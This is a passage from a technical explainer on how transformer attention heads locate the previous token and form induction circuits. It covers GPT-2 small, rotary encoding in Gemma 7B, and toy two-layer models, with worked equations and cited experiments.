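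The investigation covers one model and few prompts. Yedidia mostly judged the effects from plots of 50-token stretches and did not report the average drop in attention to the previous token over many texts. The code is public, but no one appears to have published an independent replication of the interventions. The evidence is good for the rising scores and the dip in L2H2, which are visible in that head's attention scores. It is weaker for the route from the six early heads to L4H11.

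### Could position vectors be enough?

Song and Zhong offer a simpler explanation of local attention, arguing that smooth position vectors are enough to make heads favour nearby tokens. Nearby positions have similar vectors, so a head that gives high scores to similar vectors will attend to tokens near the current one.

The smooth curve of the position vectors could explain a broad preference for recent tokens, but not how a head picks out the previous one, since the current token's position vector usually matches itself best. L2H2 seems to use the curve to favour recent tokens and a comparison of token content to exclude the current one. Position alone doesn't explain the dip or the head's failure on repeated tokens.

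A model can sometimes learn to find the previous token using position vectors alone. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu (2026) trained a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer to read four tokens and output the third. There were 30 possible tokens, and each vector had only two dimensions. The model could not learn the task without position vectors, but with them it learned a reasonable approximation.

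In Liu's model, training moved the third position's vector in the opposite direction to the other three, roughly along the line s = (1, 1). The product of the query and key matrices was

M = W_Q W_Kᵀ = [ −0.41, 1.35 ; 0.19, −2.25 ]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying by s on both sides adds up the four entries, so sᵀMs ≈ −1.1. The negative sign means that positions on the same side of the line get lower scores and positions on opposite sides get higher ones. The last position is on the positive side and the third is alone on the negative side, so the last position attends mostly to the third.

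Like L2H2, Liu's model gives the current token a lower score because the token resembles itself. But Liu's model only has to find the previous token from the last of four positions. The same arrangement would not work from the third position, because the first and second are both on the opposite side and it does not favour the second. The approximation also got worse with larger vocabularies and longer texts, and better with more dimensions. The toy model therefore shows that position vectors can be enough for a small version of the task, but not that they are enough for GPT-2 small, which has to find the previous token from more than a thousand positions.

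## A previous-token head under rotary encoding in Gemma 7B

Gemma 7B can single out the previous token with one head in its first layer, because rotary encoding makes the attention score depend directly on the distance between two tokens. GPT-2 small seems to need several layers to do the same.

### Turning position into distance

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position i, it turns the arrow through an angle gi, where g is a fixed number of radians per token (a full circle is about 6.28 radians):

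(x, y) → (x cos gi − y sin gi, x sin gi + y cos gi)

Turning an arrow doesn't change its length. Suppose that before any turning, the key's arrow is at an angle φ from the query's. The query at position i turns by gi and the key at position j by gj, so the angle between them becomes φ + g(j − i). Their dot product is

q · k = |q| |k| cos(φ + g(j − i))

The score depends on the two positions only through their difference. The same two words get the same score at positions 5 and 3 as at positions 105 and 103, provided their queries and keys are the same before rotation. In *Rotary Embeddings* (2021), EleutherAI contrasts this with adding sines and cosines to the token vectors. With addition, the score also contains terms that compare words with positions, which is why Kamoda and colleagues had to split GPT-2's scores into six parts.

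Each pair of numbers turns at its own speed, and the score adds up all the pairs:

score(i, j) = Σₘ |qₘ| |kₘ| cos(φₘ + gₘ(j − i)), with gₘ = 10,000^(−2(m − 1)/d)

This leaves out the usual division by √d. In Gemma 7B, d is 256, so there are 128 pairs. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle in 6.28 tokens. The slowest turns by about 0.0001 radians per token and takes about 58,000 tokens.

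### Building the head

To build a previous-token head, start with a single pair and give every token the same query and the same key, both of length 1. If the two arrows point the same way, φ is 0 and each token attends most to itself. Turning the query back by one step makes φ equal to g and moves the peak one token back:

score(i, j) = cos(g(i − 1 − j))

The table gives the scores for Gemma's fastest frequency and the average scores for its eight fastest frequencies, which range from 1 radian per token down to 0.60.

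| Token | Fastest frequency | Eight fastest, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Previous | 1 | 1 |
| Two back | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Four back | −0.99 | −0.66 |
| Seven back | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Nine back | −0.15 | 0.54 |

With one frequency, the current token and the token two back both score cos 1 = 0.54, well below the previous token. But the token seven back scores cos 6 = 0.96, because six steps of 1 radian almost complete a circle. The other frequencies remove this false match, because all eight waves peak at the previous token but their next peaks fall at different distances, where the waves partly cancel. The strongest remaining match nearby is nine tokens back, and it scores lower than the previous token's two neighbours.

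The head adds the waves, so the previous token's lead over its neighbours grows from 0.46 with one frequency to 2.4 with eight. Over thousands of tokens, eight waves can still nearly line up again, which is a reason to use more. However, slow frequencies add almost nothing to the lead, because their waves barely change between neighbouring positions.

Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can give the previous token a weight arbitrarily close to 1 in texts up to any fixed length. They turn the key forward instead of the query back, which has the same effect. In principle, one frequency is enough. At 1 radian per token, the score peaks at the previous token and never returns exactly to that peak, because π is irrational, so longer query and key vectors can magnify the previous token's lead. This would be impractical for long texts, since the token 711 back scores within two billionths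 of the previous one.

Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, built such a head by hand, with queries and keys of 64 numbers, and ran it on sequences of 20 tokens. A factor α controlled the length of the queries. With the usual division by √64, the previous token's attention score exceeds those of its neighbours by about 0.13α, which is 1.3 when α is 10 and 13 when α is 100. Wendler remarks that previous-token heads in real models usually look like the version with α = 100.

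### Constant queries from different words

The construction assumes that every token has the same query and the same key, but a real head computes them from vectors that differ from token to token. Wendler saw no straightforward way around this without assuming that some component of the residual stream has the same value at every token. The query and key matrices can then read that component alone.

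Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found something close to this in heads that attend at a fixed distance in the trained models Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Before rotation, the queries of such a head point in nearly the same direction for all tokens, and so do the keys. The token vectors lie roughly on a cone, so they share a component along its axis, and the query and key matrices pick out that component. This matters for a head in the first layer because there is no earlier layer to create a constant for it.

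These heads' scores therefore vary mostly with the rotation and little with the words. Consistent with this, the patterns persisted when Cheng and colleagues used randomly generated prompts. High and medium frequencies contributed most to the peaks and low frequencies contributed little, as the construction would suggest. Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent produces such heads in a shallow attention-only transformer, assuming the cone and a suitable set of frequencies. The proof shows that these conditions are sufficient in a simplified model, but it doesn't establish that large models learn the heads for this reason.

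### Heads 5 and 8 in the first layer

To find which frequencies Gemma 7B uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in its queries and keys over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs were the longest on average. The fast pairs had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern.

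In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for their use of the fastest frequencies. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. The researchers report that high-frequency use identified positional heads remarkably consistently. They don't know why the model would learn a head that attends to the current token, since the residual stream already carries that token's information forward, and they suggest that this head may be a flaw of training.

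They also published head 8's scores for the first seven tokens after BOS in one text. The previous token scored between 13.7 and 35.3, and the current token between −1.5 and 5.2. Even where the gap between the two scores is smallest, at 10.6, the previous token gets about 40,000 times as much weight as the current one.

It is less clear that head 8 follows the construction. If it followed it exactly, each previous-token score would equal |q| |k| / √d, the maximum for a query and key of those lengths. Head 5 reaches roughly 70 to 80 percent of this maximum for its own target, the current token, but head 8 reaches only 18 to 45 percent. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger gap for head 8 because it must learn a different angle for every frequency, and they consider the learned solution strikingly similar to theirs.

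That seems generous for head 8. No pair turns by more than 1 radian per token, so under the exact construction the current token would score at least 0.54 times as much as the previous one, but in head 8 it scores at most about a quarter as much. Some pairs may peak further back than the previous token, which would make the score rise more steeply from the current token to the previous one, as reading GPT-2's helix along its tangent does. Alternatively, slow pairs may subtract a similar amount from both scores. Either would also explain why the head falls so far short of the maximum.

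The lengths of the pairs are weaker evidence than the scores, because they only limit how much a frequency can contribute. A long query pair and a long key pair contribute nothing if they are at right angles. A slow pair can also add the same large amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the weights after softmax. Long slow pairs therefore don't show that low frequencies determine where Gemma's heads attend. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) makes a related distinction between a dimension's size and its frequency, and treats size only as a proxy for how much a model uses the dimension.

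Barbero and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and again found that the slow pairs were longest. One head in the last layer used high frequencies much more than the other three in its group. This head attends to the current token, so it supports the link between high frequencies and positional heads but isn't a second example of a previous-token head.

### Removing the directional part of the rotation

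An intervention by Li gives more direct evidence that models rely on the rotation. In the construction, write Δ for the distance i − j. Each pair's score is then

cos(g(Δ − 1)) = cos g cos gΔ + sin g sin gΔ

The first term is the same for a token one step back and one step ahead, so only the second term distinguishes them. Without it, a pair with g = 1 would score 0.54 for the current token and 0.29 for the previous one, and the head would attend to the current token instead of the previous one.

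In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) removed the directional term from a previously identified previous-token head in each of three rotary models, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B. This eliminated induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in all three. These heads, as trained, evidently depend on the rotation. However, small two-layer models that Li trained with a penalty on this term still learned the task in another way, though they took longer, so the rotation isn't necessary for learning it.

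Li also compared these models with four that don't use rotary encoding, including GPT-2 small. Li measured how strongly each head's combined matrix W_QᵀW_K rotates vectors, as opposed to stretching them. In each rotary model, the median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads was between the 79th and 89th percentiles of all heads in that model. In the other four models, it was between the 14th and 26th. The two groups don't overlap, but with only seven models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

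Li suggests that heads in models such as GPT-2 find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors. The low rank of L4H11 fits this idea but would also fit Yedidia's account, in which L4H11 matches information that earlier heads have copied from the previous token.

### A head that checks for an apostrophe

Gemma 7B also has a head that combines position with content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In "I'm", for example, "m" attends to the apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues attribute the previous-token part to the fastest frequencies. A much slower pair of dimensions, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, makes the head attend to BOS by default.

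In that slow pair, all tokens except BOS have roughly the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and the same key, (11.2, −3.5). Their dot product is about −85.5. The key at BOS is about (−2.5, 1.3), and its dot product with the same query is +24.9. After division by √256 = 16, the pair lowers the score of an ordinary token by about 5.3 and raises that of BOS by about 1.6. The total scores are about 2 for BOS, about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. An apostrophe one token back therefore gets about 150 times as much weight as BOS.

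The slow pair still turns by about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's full context of roughly 8,000 tokens. The angle between the learned arrows allows for this. Using the rounded values above, the dot product with BOS rises to about 34 at a distance of 3,600 tokens and is still about 21 at 8,000. In a much longer text, it would become negative. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that a head with a single frequency can't attend reliably to a chosen token at unlimited distances.

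### Leaving the slow pairs unrotated

If slow pairs are useful mainly for content, rotating them is a disadvantage in long texts. Barbero and colleagues therefore proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. They trained models with the Gemma 2B architecture from scratch on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers, using texts of 8,192 tokens. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

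| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, with slower frequencies (base 500,000) | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| 0.75-RoPE | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| 0.25-RoPE | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated did no harm. Results improved by 0.02 on Wikipedia and by less than 0.001 on FlanV2, but differences this small could be chance because only one result was reported per setting. The gap of 0.40 between NoPE and RoPE on Wikipedia is much less likely to be chance.

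The last row is some evidence against the idea that models need the fastest frequencies to find the previous token. Without them, the fastest remaining pair turns by about 0.1 radians per token, and a head that follows the construction would need scores about 90 times as large to separate the previous token from its neighbours. Yet perplexity hardly changed on Wikipedia and rose by only 0.025 on FlanV2. These models may have found the previous token over several layers, as GPT-2 seems to, or with pairs whose scores peak at other distances, but Barbero and colleagues didn't examine the models' attention heads.

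According to the model card for *Gemma 4 31B*, Google has since adopted p-RoPE in the model's global attention layers, which can read the whole text. *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the fraction as 0.25, which did worse than ordinary RoPE in the 2B experiment. Gemma 4 differs considerably from that experiment because it has contexts of up to 256,000 tokens and applies p-RoPE only in the global layers. Its other layers attend within a local window, where finding a nearby token is easier.

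### Different frequencies for different heads

Standard rotary encoding gives every head the same set of frequencies, although a previous-token head and a head that searches the whole text benefit from different ones. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens a head effectively attends to in Llama 3 8B. For head 17 in layer 29, the number stayed between 1 and 2 regardless of the text's length. For head 13 in layer 0, it was in the hundreds and grew roughly in proportion to the length.

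This difference causes problems when developers slow the rotation to extend a model to longer texts. Suppose a head's query has an offset of 1 radian, and the corresponding pair turns by 1 radian per token. If the developers halve that speed without retraining, the head attends two tokens back instead of one. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of drift in previous-token heads.

Their method, AdaRoPE, lets each head learn its own frequencies and a factor that sharpens or flattens its attention. In models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, it gave higher average benchmark accuracy than the other encodings they tried. The learned frequencies tended to be slower in deeper layers, which is consistent with the fast positional heads in Gemma's first layer but not with those in its last layer.

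*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) tests the role of frequency by controlling which frequencies a head can use. On small artificial tasks, the available frequencies controlled the pattern of the head's accuracy, and heads with access to low frequencies could do well on tasks that depend on content. The paper also proves that, by its definitions, no head can be both positional and symbolic (content-based). Gemma's apostrophe head, which depends on both a token's identity and its position, doesn't fit neatly into either category.

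### Measuring the distance to BOS

Rotary scores depend on relative distance, but a model can also use them to find a token's absolute position. BOS is always at the start, so a token's distance to BOS is its position. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) traces a case of this in ESM2-8M, a small model that fills in missing amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid in 500 sequences that begin with something else, the model still predicted methionine in most of them.

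A head in the last layer produces this prediction by attending to BOS and copying a signal that favours methionine. Its query depends on several earlier heads, most of which attend much more to BOS when the hidden amino acid comes first. To find out why, Jedryszek and Crook moved the hidden amino acid further along but gave these heads the rotation for the first position. This alone restored the preference for BOS in most of the heads, so their preference comes from distance, not content. In one head, rotation explained only 10 percent of the effect.

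Some of these early heads may be previous-token heads. BOS comes immediately before the first amino acid, so a head that always attends one token back would attend to BOS only from the first amino acid.

The last head needs both the right rotation and the query content that the earlier heads supply. At later positions, using the first position's rotation restored the methionine prediction in 1 percent of cases, using its query content did so in 34 percent, and using both did so in 93 percent. When Jedryszek and Crook gradually shifted this head's rotation, methionine's lead over the other amino acids rose and fell about every six tokens. That matches the 6.28-token cycle of the fastest frequency, which also causes the false match seven tokens back.

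The earlier heads help prevent such false matches. In the fastest pair, the query's length falls from 1.14 at the first position to 0.15 at position 10, so the wave has much less influence there. Rotation can't change the query's length, so earlier layers must cause this difference. Jedryszek and Crook studied only one model, the six-layer ESM2-8M, and leave open whether larger models work the same way. ESM2-8M also has no causal mask, so it depends on rotation for position information that Gemma could partly get from its mask.

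## From the previous-token head to induction in a two-layer model

A previous-token head moves information one token forward. An induction head in a later layer can use that information to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the two heads work together in small attention-only models, usually with 12 heads per layer.

### One repeated sequence, position by position

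Suppose the text is "BOS A B C A", where each letter stands for a token, and the model has to predict what follows the last A. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies a version of each token to the next position. At B, this adds the information "the previous token was A" to the residual stream, which still contains B's own vector.

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the last A, and its keys from the marks, and only the mark at B matches the query.

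| Token | Mark from the first layer | Score from the last A |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | BOS | 0 |
| A | BOS | 0 |
| B | A | 6 |
| C | B | 0 |
| A | C | 0 |

If a match has a score of 6, as in the table, B gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or 99 percent of the attention. The head then copies B's own token, not the mark, and raises the probability that B comes next. If the text continues with B, the head matches the new B to the mark at C in the same way, so the model can reproduce the rest of the sequence. When nothing matches, the induction heads in these models attend to the first token and add very little to the output.

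The previous-token head doesn't have to be precise. The one Elhage and colleagues found also attends somewhat to the current token and the token two back. If the head gives the previous token a weight of 0.7 and each of the other two 0.15, and a full match scores 20, then B scores 14, while the first A, C and the last A score about 3. Even among 1,000 other tokens that score 0, B gets more than 99.9 percent of the attention, because the second head's softmax amplifies the differences between scores.

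### Where K-composition enters

Write eⱼ for the vector of the token at position j, and R = W_O W_V for the matrix with which the previous-token head turns a token into a mark. If that head is perfect and the other first-layer heads are ignored, the residual stream after the first layer is

xⱼ = eⱼ + R eⱼ₋₁

Write M = W_Qᵀ W_K for the induction head's combined query and key matrices. Leaving out LayerNorm and the division by √d, its score is

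xᵢᵀ M xⱼ = eᵢᵀ M eⱼ + eᵢᵀ M R eⱼ₋₁ + (R eᵢ₋₁)ᵀ M eⱼ + (R eᵢ₋₁)ᵀ M R eⱼ₋₁

The first term compares the two tokens directly, as a one-layer model would. The second is K-composition, where the earlier head's output helps to form the key. It compares the current token i with the token before j. For induction to work, this term must be large when the two match. The third term is Q-composition, where the earlier head's output helps to form the query. The last term combines both.

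An earlier head can also affect what a later head copies, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition. This doesn't change where the later head attends.

K-composition makes the induction head's attention pattern slightly misleading. The pattern shows the last A attending to B, but it does so because of the token before B, which may get no attention from this head.

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position signals only when computing queries and keys, so the residual stream carries no position vectors for a head to copy. GPT-2's residual stream does carry them, which allows a different algorithm. A head at the last A could find the first A by its content and copy its position, and a later head could then attend one position further on. This algorithm would use Q-composition and no previous-token head, so finding induction in a model like GPT-2 doesn't by itself show which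 algorithm the model uses.

### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at B depends only on B and its position, so only the first of the four terms remains. The head can learn that B is often a plausible successor to A, but it can't detect whether B followed A in this text.

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Most of the heads in their one-layer model copy tokens, and sometimes this resembles induction. For example, the name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". They can do this only because they learned during training how that particular name splits.

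Skip-trigrams also interfere with one another. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head's weights separately determine how much "in" attends to "keep" and which tokens "keep" makes more likely, so they can't represent an arbitrary relation among three tokens.

Position signals don't let a single layer solve the problem unless the layer's size grows with the length of the text. For example, a text might contain 1,000 pairs, each a label followed by a word. One label is A, the others are all the same filler label, and the text ends with another A. The model has to predict the word that followed the first A.

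At the last position, each head outputs the sum of exp(score) × value over positions, divided by the sum of exp(score). The 1,000 words' contribution to these sums depends on the words and their positions, but not on which word came after A, because each key and value in a single layer comes from one position. The same contribution must yield the right answer wherever A appeared, so it must encode all 1,000 words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes about 15,600 bits. Each head with 64-number values has 64 numbers for the first sum and one for the second, so twelve heads at 16 bits per number can hold only 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits.

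This limit holds even if the rest of the network is as large as necessary to decode the result. The two-layer circuit avoids the limit by changing the key at the word itself, so it needs no extra capacity for each additional pair. An architecture that mixes the previous token into the keys can avoid it in one layer.

In practice, one-layer models perform poorly on much shorter texts. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated strings of characters using letter-pair frequencies from Shakespeare. In each string, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, chosen at random for that string. The model could therefore infer this successor only from an earlier occurrence of the trigger. A two-layer transformer predicted it with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every string, and 95 percent when they varied.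 A one-layer transformer reached about 55 percent.

The second-layer head responded only to the trigger characters when these were fixed, but to every repeated character when the triggers varied, so the model also had to determine when the match should outweigh the usual letter frequencies. An induction head can therefore be more or less general, depending on the training data.

### Finding the circuit in the weights

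To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. For K-composition, the measure is

‖M R‖ / (‖M‖ ‖R‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. In the published diagram, only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, had significant K-composition with second-layer heads, and there was no significant Q- or V-composition.

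That diagram was wrong because of a software bug. The faulty calculation instead measured how much a second-layer head's query used the directions that a first-layer head wrote to. An induction head paired with a previous-token head scores highly on this measure, while most other kinds of composition do not. The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows other connections. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

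The size of M R shows only that two heads are connected. To test whether the connection matches identical tokens, Elhage and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the matrix that gives the K-composition score for every pair of vocabulary tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the score for that same combination. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but the eigenvalues for the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive. The same was true of the matrices that determine how an attended token affects the output, as expected of heads that copy.

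Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads for their large K-composition, but this evidence isn't circular, because a matrix can be large without having positive eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token matches itself, so the researchers treat them as strong evidence but not proof. For example, the matrix [ −1, −3 ; 2, 4 ] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, even though its first token lowers its own score.

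They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Such a text looks nothing like the training data, and knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict it. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token.

In an ablation in the same study, Elhage and colleagues recorded all the attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns fixed and removed the paths through two successive heads. This barely affected the loss. Among the paths through a single head, those through second-layer heads mattered more than those through first-layer heads.

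Because the attention patterns were fixed, the induction heads kept attending to the right tokens and K-composition remained intact. The experiment shows that V-composition contributes little in this model, but not that induction stops without the previous-token head. A direct test would remove that head's output only from the keys of the second-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues note that a variant of their method could isolate K-composition, but they don't report results from one. Their evidence for K-composition comes from the weights and the attention patterns.

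### The circuit as an associative memory

Bietti and colleagues describe the same circuit as three lookup tables, each stored in a matrix. To store a link from a vector u to a vector v, one adds the outer product v uᵀ, a matrix whose entries are the products of their entries. A table with many links is a sum:

W = Σₖ vₖ uₖᵀ

If the u vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, multiplying W by uₖ returns vₖ, because the other terms vanish. Random vectors come close enough to meeting these conditions for the lookup to work. With the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues usually used, a typical dot product between two random vectors is about 0.09, so the lookup returns vₖ plus some noise.

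In their simplified model, the query matrix is the identity, so a single matrix M does the work of queries and keys in each layer. Write pₜ for the vector of position t, eₖ for the vector of token k and uₖ for the output vector that makes token k more likely. The second-layer head's value matrix is V and its output matrix is O. The three tables are

M₁ = Σₜ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ

M₂ = Σₖ eₖ (R eₖ)ᵀ

O = Σₖ uₖ (V eₖ)ᵀ

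The first table links each position to the one before it, which gives a previous-token head. The second links each token to its own mark and so contains the K-composition match. In the example, eₐᵀ M₂ R eₐ is close to 1 for token A, while the score for a different token's mark is close to 0. Scaling up M₂ widens this difference, which makes the attention sharp. The third table turns the copied token into a prediction.

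M₁ has a separate entry for every position because the position vectors in this model are random and stay fixed during training. GPT-2's position vectors form a smooth helix, so one rotation could work for every position. The associative-memory account explains what a previous-token head has to compute, but a trained model may store that computation more compactly.

### Why the mark must differ from the token

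R has to change the token's vector when it copies it. Suppose it didn't, so that the mark for A was simply A's own vector. After the first layer, "BOS A B C A" would then have these contents:

| Token | Contents | Score from the last A |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | BOS + BOS | 0 |
| A | A + BOS | 1 |
| B | B + A | 1 |
| C | C + B | 1 |
| A | A + C | 2 |

Each position's score is the number of vectors it shares with the last A. The last A itself scores highest, and B scores no higher than C or the first A. The vector at B contains A and B, but nothing indicates which is the current token and which came before, so copying it would promote both.

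If R maps the marks to directions nearly orthogonal to the token vectors, "this token is A" and "the previous token was A" become different signals. M₂ can then compare the token part of the query with the mark part of the key, and O can copy B without the mark. Nearly orthogonal directions are enough, so the marks don't need dimensions of their own. Bietti and colleagues point out that a random matrix approximately provides such directions when there are many dimensions.

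To test their account, they checked how many of the intended links each trained matrix returned correctly, and found that the tables describe the learned model surprisingly well. But they had frozen R and V at random values, so tokens and marks were already separate before training. They report similar observations in more standard models, where it is harder to assign a role to each matrix.

### Matching more than one token

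A single matching token is often poor evidence of what comes next. After "New", an induction head might find one earlier occurrence of "New York" and three of "New Jersey". Comparing the word before "New" as well could show which is more relevant.

To match two tokens, the candidate "York" must carry marks for "New" and the word before it, and the current "New" must carry a mark for its own previous word. The query and the key then both depend on first-layer heads, as in the fourth term of the expanded score. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models with a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose.

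D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give an exact construction. To match the last k tokens, the model uses k first-layer heads, which copy the tokens 1, 2, and up to k places back. A single second-layer head at the last position T then gives the candidate at position s the score

score(s) = Σᵣ βᵣ × match(x_{T−r+1}, x_{s−r}), for r from 1 to k

Here x is the token at a position, match is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise, and βᵣ is the value of each match. A candidate therefore gets some attention even if only part of its context matches.

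Suppose k is 2. One candidate matches both tokens and leads to X, and five others match one token and lead to Y. The scale of β determines whether the model predicts X or Y.

| β for each match | Weight on X | Weight on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

With a large β, the head counts what followed exact matches, as a simple n-gram model does. With a smaller β, it mixes evidence from longer and shorter contexts. Statisticians did the same by hand in older language models, because long contexts rarely repeat, so their counts are unreliable. The transformer also uses matches with gaps, such as a candidate where only the token two places back agrees.

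Attention to the BOS token can also make the model's predictions less confident. If the head gives BOS a constant amount of attention and its value contributes equally to all tokens, this adds a small number α to every count. Suppose there are five possible tokens, α is 1, and the current context has occurred once, followed by X. The model then gives X a probability of 2/6 instead of 1, and each of the other tokens 1/6.

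Models learned this circuit when trained on sequences with a vocabulary of five, where each token depended on the previous two. One was a standard two-layer transformer with LayerNorm and a feed-forward network. Its first-layer heads copied the tokens from one and two places back, and its second-layer head spread its attention over full and partial matches. In the models whose matching weights the researchers could read directly, a match on the more recent token counted more when that token was more informative in the data.

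These models had a learned bias for every distance between tokens, so a head could learn to attend exactly two tokens back by raising one number. A model with GPT-2's position vectors has no such biases. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not two, and they suggest that two such heads in succession may reach two tokens back instead, which would require an extra layer before the match.

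### Choosing how far back to read

The useful distance sometimes changes from text to text. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on just one earlier token. The distance to that token, or lag, is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences. The probability of one token leading to another is the same in all sequences, so the model can store it in its weights, but it has to infer the lag from each sequence.

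Their construction does this in three layers. In the first layer, each token attends to the earlier token at each possible lag, in proportion to how likely that earlier token was to produce the current one. If those probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for lags 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The head also copies the positions it attends to, which records the weights in the residual stream as evidence for each lag.

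The second layer averages this evidence over the text, using several heads to keep the evidence for each lag separate. The third layer attends to the token at the lag with the most evidence and copies it. Lags are counted from the token being predicted, so a lag of 1 is the current token and a lag of 3 is the token two places back. Unlike ordinary induction, which looks for a matching context, the third-layer head selects a token by its distance, so it doesn't need a repeated token.

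Trained three-layer models performed about as well as picking the most likely lag by direct calculation, and the attention maps of their first and third layers closely resembled the construction. The second layer varied more. Two-layer models failed on lags of 1, 2 and 3 with every combination of heads tested, but the researchers haven't proved that two layers are too few. They also haven't proved that the evidence always favours the true lag, except in special cases such as a choice between two lags.

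### How far the picture carries over to large models

Elhage and colleagues say that large models form many induction heads, built mainly from K-composition with a previous-token head, but they leave the evidence to later work. They also warn that feed-forward layers, which their small models lack, hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and interact with many of the heads.

The heads behave fairly similarly in larger models. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it the first time. They averaged over 5,000 orders to cancel out associations between words. To choose heads for ablation, they ranked them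 by an induction score, which is the average attention from each token in a repeated sequence to the token after its first occurrence.

The table gives the probability of the correct successor in the instruction-tuned models after removing the 1 or 100 highest-ranked heads. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 500 words would give each one 0.2 percent.

| Model | 1 head removed | 100 heads removed |
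|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.30% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.42% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07% | 0.06% |

Removing random heads usually raised the probability, so the drop is not just general damage. Llama had almost no preference for the successor to begin with. It may still have induction heads, because a single repeated word in a list of unrelated words is a weak cue that the list is starting again. When the prompt contained examples of lists being copied in order, removing the high-scoring heads harmed both Llama and Qwen more than removing random ones.

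The induction scores are puzzling. Mistral's instruction-tuned version averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Taken literally, this would mean that most of its heads give about half their attention to one token out of more than a thousand. The ranking could still be sound if Bajaj and colleagues rescaled the scores.

The ablations show that these heads matter for continuing a sequence, but not that they find the right token through K-composition with a previous-token head. Evidence for that link comes from Li's intervention on previous-token heads in rotary models, which eliminated induction, and from Yedidia's "turtle" and "pirate" test in GPT-2 small. Neither experiment traces a previous-token head's output into the keys of a particular induction head, so the exact route in these models is still inferred from the two-layer case.

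## The order in which the two heads are learned

The simplest models that researchers have analysed first learn to copy tokens from the context to their output, then learn to match the current token against earlier ones, and sharpen the previous-token head last. This is roughly the reverse of the order one would expect, since the induction head reads what the previous-token head writes. It is less clear whether models trained on ordinary text learn in the same order as these simple models.

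### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form abruptly after about 1 to 3 billion tokens in models of any size with at least two layers, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider report in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). At about the same time, the training loss drops sharply and the model gets better at using its context.

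This coincidence doesn't show which head came first, because the loss falls only once the whole circuit works. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the problem with a toy model in which three learned vectors multiply one another. A version with single numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose the model's output is abc, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

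da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

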